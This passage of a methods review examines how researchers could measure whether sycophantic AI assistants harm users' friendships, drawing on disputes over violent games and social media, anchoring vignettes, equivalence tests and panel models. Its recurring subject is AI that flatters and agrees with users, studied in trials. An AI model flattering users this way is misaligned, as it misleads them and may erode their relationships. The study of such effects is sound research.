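A friend, partner or flatmate can report what a participant is like to deal with, including whether she listens, sulks or apologises. These reports cover weeks of ordinary life and don't depend on how the participant sees herself. If the friend hasn't used the assigned AI, it can't have directly changed the friend's standards. *Future Directions in Aggression Research* (2026) recommends, among other tools, asking people short questions repeatedly during daily life. To reduce errors of memory, both people could answer a few on their phones each evening, such as whether they had disagreed that day and who tried to end the disagreement.

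Participants will probably nominate people who like them, and those people may be too loyal to complain. Many also won't reply. In a trial with 800 participants, a 60% reply rate would raise the smallest effect that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting from a *d* of 0.20 to about 0.26. Researchers will also miss the worst damage if the friends who don't reply are the ones who have fallen out with participants.

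### When the standard moves

Suppose a woman rates how well her best friend understands her at 6 out of 7. She then spends three weeks with an AI that seems to grasp everything at once, and rates the same friend at 5. The friend has behaved as before. Her rating may have fallen because she now wants more from a friend, as the comparison account predicts. Or she may be as happy with the friend as ever, but now keep the top of the scale for something she hadn't experienced before.

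Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the AI may change how people rate. So the 0.20 drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found could reflect worse relationships, higher standards or a different use of the scale.

Anchoring vignettes can help separate these. They are short fictional cases that everyone rates on the same scale as their own situation. Gary King and colleagues made the method well known in 2004 with a study of political influence. In the raw answers, people in China reported more say over their government than people in Mexico did. The order reversed once the researchers used ratings of the same fictional citizens to adjust for how each group used the scale.

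In a trial of AI, participants could rate how well people understand each other in three fixed conversations. In the first, a friend keeps looking at his phone. In the second, he listens but hurries to give advice. In the third, he asks questions until he has the whole story. The table gives invented averages for two possible outcomes. In both, the group using the sycophantic AI rates its own friends 0.4 points lower than the group using the neutral AI.

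| What people rate | Neutral AI | Sycophantic AI, if standards or scale use changed | Sycophantic AI, if the friendships changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own friend | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Friend with the phone | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Friend who hurries to advise | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Friend who asks questions | 6.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Average of the three fictional friends | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Own friend minus that average | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

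Everyone rates the same fictional conversations, so if those ratings fall, the raters must have changed. In the middle column, the ratings of the fictional conversations fall by as much as the ratings of real friends, so the adjusted difference is zero. In the last column, only the ratings of the participants' own friends fall. Perhaps the AI gave selfish advice that damaged those friendships.

King and colleagues wanted to remove differences in how people used the scale. In research on AI, the 0.4-point fall in the middle column may be what researchers are looking for, so they should report it as a separate result rather than just subtract it.

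Vignettes can't show whether that fall reflects a higher standard or only a different use of the rating scale, because either would lower the ratings of the fictional friends. Ratings of something unrelated, such as the service in a fictional restaurant, would help a little. If those fall too, people have probably become harsher raters in general. Otherwise, the best evidence is how people behave. A woman who wants more from her friend is likely to take fewer problems to him, cut conversations short or strike him as more impatient. If none of this happens over several months, her lower ratings do little harm.

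The adjustment also assumes that people judge real and fictional friends by the same standard, and they may not. Suppose the sycophantic group becomes stricter about the fictional friends but, out of loyalty, still rates its own friends 5.7. Its adjusted score is then 5.7 − 3.9 = 1.8, compared with 1.4 in the neutral group. The friendships appear to have improved by 0.4 points, although they haven't changed.

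Another assumption is that everyone interprets a vignette the same way. When the fictional friend asks, "How do you think your brother felt?", someone who has used a neutral AI may see interest, while someone who has used a constantly agreeable one for three weeks may see an accusation. The second person's lower rating then reflects a change in how she perceives disagreement, and subtracting it would hide an important effect. Researchers can check for this by also asking people what the fictional friend was trying to do.

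An AI may also shift ratings unevenly, with most of the change near the top of the scale. Suppose ratings of the three fictional friends fall from 2.5, 4.4 and 6.0 to 2.4, 4.1 and 5.5, an average fall of 0.3. In the neutral group, the real friend's rating of 5.7 was 81% of the way from the second fictional friend's to the third's. The same position on the new scale is 5.24, a fall of 0.46. Subtracting the average fall would leave a false drop of 0.16, but comparing positions would correctly show no change. Vignettes therefore work best when some are rated slightly above people's real friends and some slightly below.

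The costs in the following table are rough and relative to a short online questionnaire.

| Measure | What it captures | Main bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted effort to be understood by a named person | Social expectations | Mood just after talking to the AI | Very low |
| Satisfaction or partner responsiveness scale | How people judge their relationships | Changed standards or use of the scale | Very low |
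| The same scale with anchoring vignettes | Whether the raters or the relationships changed | Different standards for real and fictional friends | Low, plus testing the vignettes |
| Receptiveness to opposing views | Tolerance that people report | Wanting to seem open-minded | Very low |
| Time spent with a stranger who disagrees, and ratings of the stranger | Tolerance in practice | Boredom, or staying to win | Moderate: a partner for every participant and a large sample |
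| Coded discussion of a real dispute | How people behave in conflict | The camera, the partner's conduct and the participant's motives | High: two people, a recording and two coders |
| Set dispute with a trained actor | Ability to apologise and see the other side | Best behaviour in an artificial setting | High: actors and coders |
| Negotiation for money | Ability to find terms | Leaves out guilt and hurt feelings | Moderate: pairs and payments |
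| Reports from a friend or partner | What the participant is like to deal with | Loyalty and missing replies | Moderate: a second person for every participant |

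## How should small and conflicting results be combined and judged?

Trials will still disagree even with better measures. Psychologists who averaged dozens of experiments and surveys on violent video games reached opposite conclusions. Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele (2019) re-examined three of these meta-analyses: one by Anderson and colleagues, a sceptical one by Christopher Ferguson, and a later one by Prescott, Sargent and Hull. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*, they concluded that the results were more consistent than people believed, and that the dispute came partly from how each team had reported them.

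### Looking past the average

Most meta-analyses report an average effect and whether it differs significantly from zero. Two teams with averages of .06 and .08 can seem to contradict each other because only one average is significant. The average also hides variation, since a treatment that helps some people and harms others can have an average effect of zero.

Mathur and VanderWeele instead estimated what share of the true effects exceeds a chosen threshold. If the true effects in different studies follow a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *τ*, then

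share above *q* = 1 − Φ((*q* − *μ*)/*τ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *x*. They estimated that at least 80% of the effects were above zero, though most were small. After they corrected the data of Anderson and colleagues for publication bias, the average correlation was .14, with about 76% of the effects above .10 and 10% above .20. They put practically all of these effects above zero, although some of the studies had found negative ones. That isn't a contradiction. A study's result is the true effect plus chance error, so a small study of a weak positive effect can easily come out negative.

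In *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence*, Drummond and colleagues object that this approach treats the three meta-analyses as equally sound and takes even tiny effects to be real. A small bias shared by every study could produce such effects. Suppose the true correlations average zero, with a *τ* of .05, so that half are positive and half negative. If badly matched games and flexible scoring add .06 to every result, the formula gives 1 − Φ(−.06/.05), or 88% of effects above zero. More studies with the same flaws would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true 50%. Mathur and VanderWeele themselves say that their analysis doesn't settle the disputes over method.

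Drummond and colleagues also point out that experiments on extrasensory perception have produced statistically significant effects of about the same size. They conclude that the effects of violent games are so small as to be practically meaningless. The comparison better supports the conclusion that psychologists can't easily tell a real effect of that size from flaws in their methods, since they can get a small positive average for a power that almost certainly doesn't exist. It doesn't show whether a real effect of that size would matter. It is far more plausible that games affect aggression than that people can read minds, so the same evidence should leave a reader more confident that the effect of games is real.

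### Twenty-seven experiments on social media

Ferguson was also at the centre of a more recent dispute, over *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link with Mental Health?* (2024), in which he pooled 27 experiments. In most of them, researchers asked people to reduce or give up social media for a day to several weeks, and in a few they had people use it briefly. A positive *d* meant that social media did harm. The average was 0.088 (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.197). He wrote that this undermined the claim by Jonathan Haidt, Jean Twenge and others that less social media would improve teenagers' mental health.

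Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024), a series of three posts in their newsletter, After Babel. In the second post, they allege that Ferguson gave one experiment a sample of 600, although only 297 people finished it. They also say he included a study in which teenagers went without their phones for one school day, and another in which people posted more status updates than usual. Finally, they say he averaged different outcomes within each study, such as depression, loneliness and life satisfaction, without recording which ones he used.

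One disagreement concerns an experiment by Lepp and Barkley, in which 40 people spent half an hour on each of four activities. Their mood fell while they used social media, but it fell further while they sat in a quiet room doing nothing. Lepp and Barkley had called the quiet room a control condition, so Ferguson compared social media with the quiet room and recorded a benefit of 0.365 for social media, the largest in his data. After Babel objects that sitting idle is itself unpleasant, and reports that Lepp sided with the critics. Ferguson replied that he was comfortable with his interpretation.

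In the third post, David Stein, who works with Haidt and Rausch, changed this one result to a harm of 0.27. The overall average rose from 0.088 to 0.106 and became statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). A change of 0.018 is too small to matter for anyone's mental health, but it was enough to reverse the main conclusion. Stein's replacement also has a weakness, because it compares people's mood before and after using social media without a comparison condition.

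With all of Stein's corrections, the average effect was 0.146 (0.048 to 0.244). When he instead kept Ferguson's original effect sizes but included only the 11 studies that measured depression or anxiety, the average was 0.26. After Babel stresses that every error favoured Ferguson's conclusion. That may be true, but critics tend to look hardest at the studies that weaken their case. Stein did not change the largest positive effect among those 11 studies, a *d* of 0.80 from a one-week experiment.

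Matthew Jané, who had no background in social media research, criticised both sides' statistics. In *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"* (2024), he points out that Ferguson had treated his average as if it were the effect of social media in general. When Jané reran the analysis, the true effects varied widely, with a *τ* of 0.24. Mathur and VanderWeele's formula puts about 65% of them above zero and 30% above 0.21, the threshold below which Ferguson had said an effect wouldn't matter. About 10% would be benefits of at least 0.21. Some of this variation may come from the errors in the data, but an average near zero doesn't mean that social media affects nobody.

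Haidt and Rausch had divided the experiments by length after seeing the results, and had taken simple averages that gave a study of 90 people as much weight as one of 1,661. They reported a harm of 0.20 in the experiments they classed as lasting several weeks. With proper weighting, the estimate was 0.18, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.36. After this criticism, Haidt and Rausch added weighted averages and confidence intervals to their first post. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this* (2024), Jané adds that excluding experiments of exactly two weeks from the longer group cut the effect by about half.

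### Does the length of the break matter?

Haidt and Rausch expected heavy users to go through withdrawal, feeling worse for some days after quitting and better later. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, found that pattern in Ferguson's data. Breaks of less than a week made people worse off (*d* = −0.175) and longer ones made them better off (*d* = 0.156), with the best results at around three weeks. But Thrul and colleagues took their effect sizes from Ferguson's database, and both After Babel and Jané had criticised its errors.

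When Jané fitted a straight line to the same results, each extra week made almost no difference. That result deserves some caution, partly because he entered two experiments by Hunt and colleagues as lasting one week, whereas After Babel lists them as three and four weeks. Both found above-average benefits, so correcting their lengths would make the line show more benefit from longer breaks. The only ten-week study has the opposite effect on the line, but After Babel considers it a failed experiment because participants who cut down on three apps spent more time on messaging instead.

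Later teams collected the studies again from scratch. The table gives the main estimates. A positive number means that people felt better after cutting down on social media, or felt worse because of it.

| Synthesis | Evidence | Average effect | Did longer breaks help more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson (2024) | 27 experiments | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | Not tested |
| Stein's corrections to Ferguson | 25 of the same experiments | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.24) | Not tested |
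| Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction* | 32 articles, 5,544 people | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) | Not consistently |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026) | 35 studies, 7,160 people | 0.22 for depressive symptoms (0.12 to 0.32) | Yes, for depressive symptoms |

PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes another meta-analysis, which found that breaks of any length had no significant effect on good mood, bad mood or life satisfaction. The choice of outcomes may explain part of the difference, since a person's symptoms of depression can ease a little without her becoming more satisfied with her life.

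The two sides have moved only a little. Ferguson admitted errors in the sample sizes and promised corrections. Haidt and Rausch now count the experiments as one of seven lines of evidence, and in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026) they call the evidence of severe and widespread harm overwhelming. Jané started a continuously updated meta-analysis, but its website, *The Effect of Social Media Reduction on Depression and Anxiety*, reports that he has taken down the preliminary results over concerns about data quality. Several tasks remain, beginning with recalculating every effect size.

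The experiments support a position between the two. A short break from social media seems to make adults feel slightly better on average. But people who take a break know they are taking one, and the effect of 0.17 is no larger than the average shift of 0.21 that researchers get by telling participants the hypothesis. Burnell and colleagues also found only trials of students and other adults, so their average is weak evidence about the younger teenagers at the centre of the public debate.

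### What does a fifth of a point look like?

The AI trials raise the same question of size. After three weeks, average satisfaction was 5.51 for people using the sycophantic AI and 5.70 for those using the neutral one. That gap could reflect either a drop of exactly one point for 19 people in every 100 and no change for the rest, or a drop of about a fifth of a point for everyone, which few would notice.

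A small shift in the average can also cause a larger proportional change in the share of people with very low or very high ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.95, about 37 people in 1,000 rate their social life below the midpoint of 4 with the neutral AI, and about 56 do with the sycophantic AI. That is 19 more people in 1,000, an increase of about half. These figures are rough because ratings stop at 7 and so can't follow a bell curve exactly.

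Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects on individuals can add up to meaningful consequences across hundreds of millions of users. Among 100 million users, for example, 19 in 1,000 would be 1.9 million people. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) describes a charity's similar argument about social media, that an effect of only 0.09 standard deviations could do substantial harm across the millions or billions of young people who use it.

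Ferguson has long rejected such arguments, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is that an effect can be too small to matter. He told Scientific American that the effect in the meta-analysis by Hull's team was so small as to be essentially meaningless. The other is that a small effect may not exist at all. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on social media use in adolescence*, he said that the effects in a different study were small enough to be statistical noise.

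"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for the second problem. In a survey of 10,000 people, a correlation of .05 is five standard errors from zero, so chance is a very poor explanation. But loneliness could produce such a correlation even if the app had no effect. Random assignment removes that error from the AI trials, but it doesn't remove others, such as the error that arises when the chatbots being compared differ in more than how much they agree. Multiplying an estimated effect by 100 million users also multiplies any such error.

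Even if the effect is real, it should be multiplied only by the number of users who discuss personal dilemmas like those in the trial, and many users never do. If only one user in ten has such conversations, and the rest are unaffected, the average drop across all users is 0.019 points instead of 0.19.

The number of users matters most to a developer, who can change an assistant for everyone at once and may find even a tiny improvement worthwhile. It matters much less to a woman deciding whether to ask an AI about her brother, because her own risk is no larger when 100 million people use the assistant.

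Other people's use could change her risk in another way. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, distinguishes the effect on one person who quits from the effect when everyone around her quits too. Adapted to AI, let *Y*(*a*, *b*) be a woman's satisfaction, where *a* is 1 if she uses a sycophantic AI and 0 if she doesn't, and *b* is the same for her friends. Then

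*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) = [*Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0)] + [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0)].

The first bracket is her own use and the second is her friends' use. A trial that assigns AIs to unconnected individuals can't measure the second. Her friends might all grow less patient and make every conversation harder, or they might take their complaints to an AI and become easier company. So Felton's point is a good reason not to treat small trial results as proof of small effects on society, but not a reason to assume large ones.

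### When small effects grow and when they fade

Psychologists often defend small effects by saying that they accumulate. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues reply that anyone who relies on accumulation should also explain why nothing will counteract it. They describe forces that favor accumulation and forces that work against it, and most have an obvious counterpart in AI use.

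| Makes an effect larger | Makes an effect smaller |
|---|---|
| Repetition: each flattering conversation adds a little | Habituation: the user stops noticing the praise |
| Cascades: an impatient user makes her friends impatient too | Counter-responses: she discounts the flattery, or a friend objects to her behaviour |
| Interaction: the AI affects people more if they have nobody else to ask | Set points: her satisfaction drifts back to its usual level |

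The balance between accumulation and fading matters a great deal. Suppose each week with a sycophantic AI adds a fixed amount to an effect, and a fixed share of the accumulated effect fades before the next week's amount is added. The following cases all produce an effect of 0.20 standard deviations after three weeks.

| Share that fades each week | Added each week | After 3 weeks | After a year |
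|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 0.20 | 3.47 |
| 10% | 0.074 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.114 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The first row is implausible, because an effect of 3.47 would leave almost every user less satisfied than almost every non-user. Some of the effect must therefore fade, but the other two rows still differ by a factor of three. In the three-week trial, the shift towards AI advice appeared early and then held steady, which looks more like the last row. That is one outcome over a very short time, so claims that the effects of AI will build up remain guesses.

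### How small is too small?

Ferguson preregistered *d* = 0.21 as the smallest effect of interest. Jané objects that he gave no good reason for that value. Still, setting a threshold in advance lets a researcher test whether an effect is too small to matter, which an ordinary significance test can't do.

An equivalence test does this by reversing the usual burden of proof. The researcher picks a smallest effect of interest, Δ, and runs two tests. One asks whether the data rule out an effect of +Δ or more, and the other whether they rule out −Δ or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the effect is too small to matter by the chosen standard. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% at one end.)

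Take the result on feeling understood by other people in the three-week trial. The difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups was *d* = −0.08. With about 340 people in each group the standard error is about 0.077, so the 90% interval is

−0.08 ± 1.645 × 0.077, or about −0.207 to 0.047.

If Δ is 0.20, the interval extends past the limit by less than 0.01 and the test fails, but with Ferguson's 0.21 the test passes. A researcher who chose Δ after seeing the data could therefore report whichever result she preferred. The table shows the same calculation for other outcomes from the trial.

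| Outcome | *d* | 90% interval | Δ = 0.10 | Δ = 0.20 | Δ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by people | −0.08 | −0.21 to 0.05 | Undecided | Undecided | Too small to matter |
| Time with others | −0.03 | −0.16 to 0.10 | Undecided | Too small to matter | Too small to matter |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.14 | Undecided | Too small to matter | Too small to matter |
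| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.07 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The drop in satisfaction is statistically significant, but the trial can't show whether it is large enough to matter by any of these standards. To show that it matters, the whole interval would have to lie beyond −Δ. The trial does provide fairly good evidence that three weeks of sycophantic AI don't change how much time people spend with others by as much as 0.20.

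In the social media dispute, the same test gives different results before and after Stein's corrections. In Jané's rerun of Ferguson's data, the 90% interval for the average effect runs from about −0.01 to 0.19, so the average is smaller than 0.21. After Stein's corrections, the upper end of the interval rises to about 0.23, and the test can no longer rule out an average of 0.21 or more. Even the first result applies only to the average. Jané's estimate of the variation implies that many individual experiments could still have true effects larger than 0.21.

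Choosing Δ is harder than running the test. One approach is to ask people twice, several weeks apart, how satisfied they are, and the second time also ask whether their social life has become better, become worse or stayed the same. If satisfaction has dropped by 0.4 points on average among those who say "a little worse", then 0.4 is roughly the smallest change that people notice. By that standard, a drop of 0.19 is too small for a typical user to notice, but a developer with millions of users might reasonably care about a drop smaller than 0.4. The threshold should therefore depend on the decision being made, and a trial could register one threshold for users and another for developers.

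Smaller thresholds require larger samples. If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test with a threshold of Δ standard deviations needs about 17/Δ² people in each group for an 80% chance of success. That is about 430 per group for a Δ of 0.20 and 1,700 for a Δ of 0.10.

### What researchers could agree on now

Only a few trials of AI and human relationships exist, so researchers can still settle much of this before anyone has a result to defend. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, blame much of the confusion over social media on vague measures. "Screen time" doesn't distinguish messaging a friend from scrolling through strangers' photographs. "AI use" would be just as vague, since it covers both getting help with homework and seeking comfort after a breakup.

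The most urgent need is for shared outcome measures. A careless reviewer could already average three results from the AI experiments: a fall of 0.26 in willingness to repair a relationship, a fall of 0.20 in satisfaction, and an improvement of 0.04 in social health. The average, a fall of 0.14, would be meaningless, because the first result compares agreement with disapproval, the second compares it with neutrality, and the third concerns warmth. If each team included one common measure of expectations, one of tolerance and one of conflict skill alongside its own measures, reviewers could average results for the same outcome. Teams should also publish the mean, standard deviation and number of people for each group. Ferguson's public data left out the means and standard deviations behind his effect sizes, which is partly why others have argued about them for so long.

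Teams could also submit their trials as registered reports, which journals review and accept before the data exist. Reviewers can then object to a bad choice of comparison while there is still time to change it, a check that preregistration alone does not provide. The plan should include Δ, so that teams can report an effect as too small to matter rather than just report that they failed to find one.

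Opponents could also run a trial together, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. Suppose one side believes sycophantic AI lowers satisfaction with friends and the other doubts it. They would agree on the two chatbots, the questionnaire and a Δ of 0.10, then recruit 1,700 people per group. An interval entirely below −0.10 would support the first side, one entirely between −0.10 and 0.10 would support the second, and anything else would mean they needed more data. Both sides would sign these terms before the trial began, and a third party would analyse the results.

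If Ferguson and Haidt had worked this way, they would have had to decide whether sitting in an empty room is a control condition before either knew which answer helped him. Such projects are slow and don't always end in agreement. Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig tried one in 2001 on a common error in judging probabilities, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They still interpreted some of the results differently, but they were at least arguing about the same data. The teams behind the main AI trials share several members, so they would have to look for opponents elsewhere, perhaps among the researchers who have long doubted the effects of games and social media.

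## Can surveys that follow users over time show cause and effect?

Even a well-planned trial of AI assistants may be too short. If people lose skill at handling conflict because they stop practising it, the loss should take months or years, and few people would let a researcher choose their chatbot for that long. Panel surveys ask the same people the same questions several times and can run for years. They also capture real use, in which people pick their own assistant, talk to it as much as they like, and ask it about birthday parties as well as their marriages.

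But nobody assigns that use at random. A woman who already finds other people tiring may turn to a chatbot because it is easier company. Researchers call this reverse causation, because the supposed effect is really the cause. A third factor, such as a move to a new city, could also explain both the chatbot use and the trouble with people. Researchers who survey people only once can't tell these possibilities apart. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps, because causes come before effects, but less than one might expect.

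### Violent games over several years

Psychologists have long followed young players of violent games in this way. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression*, pooled 24 such studies, with over 17,000 participants and gaps between surveys of three months to four years. They asked whether people who played more violent games became more physically aggressive than others who started out equally aggressive. The average association was β = 0.11, meaning that someone one standard deviation above average in violent play was later 0.11 standard deviations more aggressive. It fell to 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.10) when they included all the other controls available in each study.

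Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) pooled 28 samples, with about 21,000 young people, from longitudinal studies of aggressive game play and aggressive behaviour. The average effect was 0.06 (0.03 to 0.08). They had preregistered 0.10 as the smallest effect they would count as meaningful, so they concluded that the studies didn't support a meaningful long-term effect. They also scored each study on six good practices, with one point for each, and three of the practices made a clear difference to the results. The ten studies with at least three points averaged only 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03).

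| Practice | Average effect in studies with it | Average effect in studies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised measure of aggression | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Clinically validated measure of aggression | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Independent ratings of how violent the games are | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Studies that follow these practices deserve more trust. A standardised measure leaves researchers less room to choose a convenient score. Independent ratings of a game's violence help because an aggressive teenager may notice more violence in the same game than a gentle one. If the teenagers' own ratings were used, violent play would then be linked to aggression even if the game had no effect.

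But the better studies also differed from the others in who took part. Many of the studies with Latino participants, for example, used a clinically validated questionnaire. Only five samples used one, and questionnaires designed to detect serious problems may miss ordinary shoving. The analysis of the ten best studies was also exploratory.

If the effects of violent games accumulated, studies with longer gaps between surveys should find larger effects. Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in those studies, though this doesn't rule out effects accumulating in AI users.

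### Why 0.08 led to opposite conclusions

The dispute was partly about how to describe a small effect. Ferguson dismissed the effect of 0.08 as meaningless, and Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression?* notes that it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in aggression. In the article, Jay Hull defended the result with one of his earlier studies, which had found a similar effect of 0.083. In that study, schools sent 9% of frequent players of violent games to the principal's office for fighting over eight months, compared with 4.8% of those who rarely played them.

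Both descriptions are accurate. If the frequent and rare players formed two groups of equal size, rates of 9% and 4.8% would give a correlation of 0.083, and squaring that gives 0.7% of the variation. The risk is nearly twice as high for frequent players. If games caused that difference, about 96 in every 100 frequent players would have had the same outcome anyway, but a head teacher with 1,000 pupils would still have good reason to care about the effect.

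The more important disagreement was over whether games caused it. Ferguson suspected that flaws in the studies had produced the association. A threshold of 0.10 is partly meant to guard against such flaws, but it can't distinguish them from a real effect of 0.08. Drummond and colleagues concede that the right threshold is disputed. One of their reviewers wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2.

Better measurement can help more than a threshold. In the registered report *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) surveyed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15 and had their carers rate their aggressive behaviour. The teenagers named the games they had played most in the past month, and a coder who didn't know the study's purpose looked up each game's official violence rating.

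The raw correlation was 0.08. After the researchers adjusted for gender and for how aggressive the teenagers said they generally were, it was 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.10). This is strong evidence against the correlation of 0.21 from earlier surveys, which the researchers had set out to test, but weak evidence against 0.08, which lies inside the interval. Adjusting for general aggressiveness may have removed part of a real effect, since games could affect behaviour by making teenagers more aggressive in general. Because this was a single survey rather than a panel, it couldn't have shown whether the gaming or the behaviour came first, even if it had found an association.

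### How stable differences can look like an effect

Many researchers analyse panel data with a cross-lagged panel model. Let *T* be how tiring someone finds other people and *C* how much she uses a chatbot, with the numbers 1 and 2 marking two surveys. The model consists of two equations:

*T*₂ = *a* × *T*₁ + *b* × *C*₁ + error

*C*₂ = *c* × *C*₁ + *d* × *T*₁ + error

Researchers often read *b* as the effect of chatbot use on how tiring people find others, and *d* as the reverse effect. Adjusting for *T*₁ is supposed to remove the differences people started with. The invented data below show how this can fail. Four people report how many minutes a day they use a chatbot and rate how tiring they find others, from 1 to 7.

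| | Minutes in January, May and September | How tiring others are in January, May and September |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70, 60, 50 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Ben | 70, 60, 50 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Cara | 10, 20, 30 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Dan | 10, 20, 30 | 3, 4, 5 |

Ann and Cara both rated others 5 in January. By May, the rating from Ann, the heavy user, had risen to 6, while Cara's had fallen to 4. The model fits all four people's answers from January to May perfectly, with *b* equal to one point for every 30 minutes of daily use, so the chatbot appears to be doing considerable damage.

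I made up these numbers so that the chatbot has no effect. Ann and Ben usually rate others 6, and Cara and Dan usually rate them 4. Ann had a good January and Cara a bad one, and by May both were back to normal. Chatbot use predicted the change only because it indicated which people usually find others tiring. A single January score measures someone's usual level imperfectly, so adjusting for it removes only part of the stable difference between people.

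The same thing can happen with realistic numbers. Suppose use has no effect, but stable differences between people produce a correlation of *r* between use and the outcome, whether researchers measure both in the same survey or in different ones. If people's outcome scores in the two surveys correlate at *k*, the model gives

*b* = *r*(1 − *k*)/(1 − *r*²).

*Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour* reports that stable differences explained about two thirds of the variation in adolescents' attachment, empathy, gratitude and helpfulness. If *k* is 0.67 and *r* is 0.20, the false effect *b* is 0.07, close to the 0.08 from research on violent games. Stable differences alone could therefore produce an effect of about that size, though this doesn't prove the games result false, because those studies also adjusted for other differences between players. If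 *r* and *k* are both 0.5, the false effect is 0.33, the same as in an example from *Inconclusive prospective associations between maternal emotional expressiveness and children’s callous-unemotional traits*, where a common cause produces the whole effect.

*The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested randomly chosen pairs of correlated variables from a large panel study and found evidence of causal effects in almost all of them. A positive result from this model therefore isn't much use as evidence of cause and effect. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, recommends models that separate stable differences from temporary changes.

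### Comparing people with themselves

The best known of these is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It splits each answer into parts:

*T* = average of everyone in that survey + the person's usual distance from that average + *T*\*

*C* = average of everyone in that survey + the person's usual distance from that average + *C*\*

Here *T*\* and *C*\* are temporary departures from a person's own usual level. The model then links only these departures:

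*T*\*₂ = *a* × *T*\*₁ + *b* × *C*\*₁ + error

Now *b* measures whether someone who uses a chatbot more than she usually does later finds people more tiring than she usually does. In the invented data, Ann and Ben used the chatbot ten minutes more than usual in January, and Cara and Dan used it ten minutes less. All four gave their usual ratings in May, so *b* is zero.

A real analysis needs far more people. It also needs at least three surveys, since two can't separate a lasting difference from a temporary one. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* warns that results from small samples can be unstable with fewer than four surveys.

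The random-intercept model can't remove causes that change over time. Suppose a woman's closest friend has a baby in March. The woman sees less of her friend, talks to a chatbot more and, by July, finds her other acquaintances a strain. Her chatbot use rose above its usual level before her ratings changed, but the baby led to both changes. *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders* explains that shared causes like this can produce false effects even in the random-intercept model if they last from one survey to the next.

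The interval between surveys matters too. Suppose one month of heavy use increases how tiring someone finds other people by 0.20 standard deviations, and a tenth of the effect fades each week. About 0.03 will be left four months later, and a survey would need nearly 9,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting an association that small. If half the effect fades each week, almost nothing will be left. Surveys two weeks apart would catch such an effect but could miss one that takes a year to build up.

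The model can also hide a real effect. If an assistant permanently raised someone's expectations before the first survey, the model treats her higher ratings as part of her usual level and doesn't count them as an effect. Separating lasting from temporary differences is also uncertain, because omitted causes that change over time can look like stable differences (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2024, *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component*). *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* disputes Lucas's advice for this family of models. Researchers should therefore choose a model based on the effect they expect and report whether other reasonable models give the same result.

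A study of two shooting games shows both the value and the limits of better data. *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect* (Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues, 2022) used server records of how long 2,580 people had played *Apex Legends* or *Outriders*. The players also reported how often they felt angry, three times at two-week intervals. In the random-intercept model, an extra hour of play a day was followed by a change in anger of about −0.01 points on a seven-point scale for one game and −0.02 for the other.

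Johannes and colleagues call these effects practically zero, which is fair for the estimates, but the confidence interval around the largest standardised effect ran from −0.20 to 0.13, so the data can't exclude an effect of 0.08. The researchers also point out that people with more leisure may both play more and feel less frustrated, which could hide a harmful effect. At most 3% of the players invited agreed to take part, and they may have been mostly people who find the games relaxing.

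### What surveys of chatbot users have found

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) is the strongest panel study of chatbots and social life so far. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered every time (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially, such as for companionship or advice on life decisions.

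People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected.

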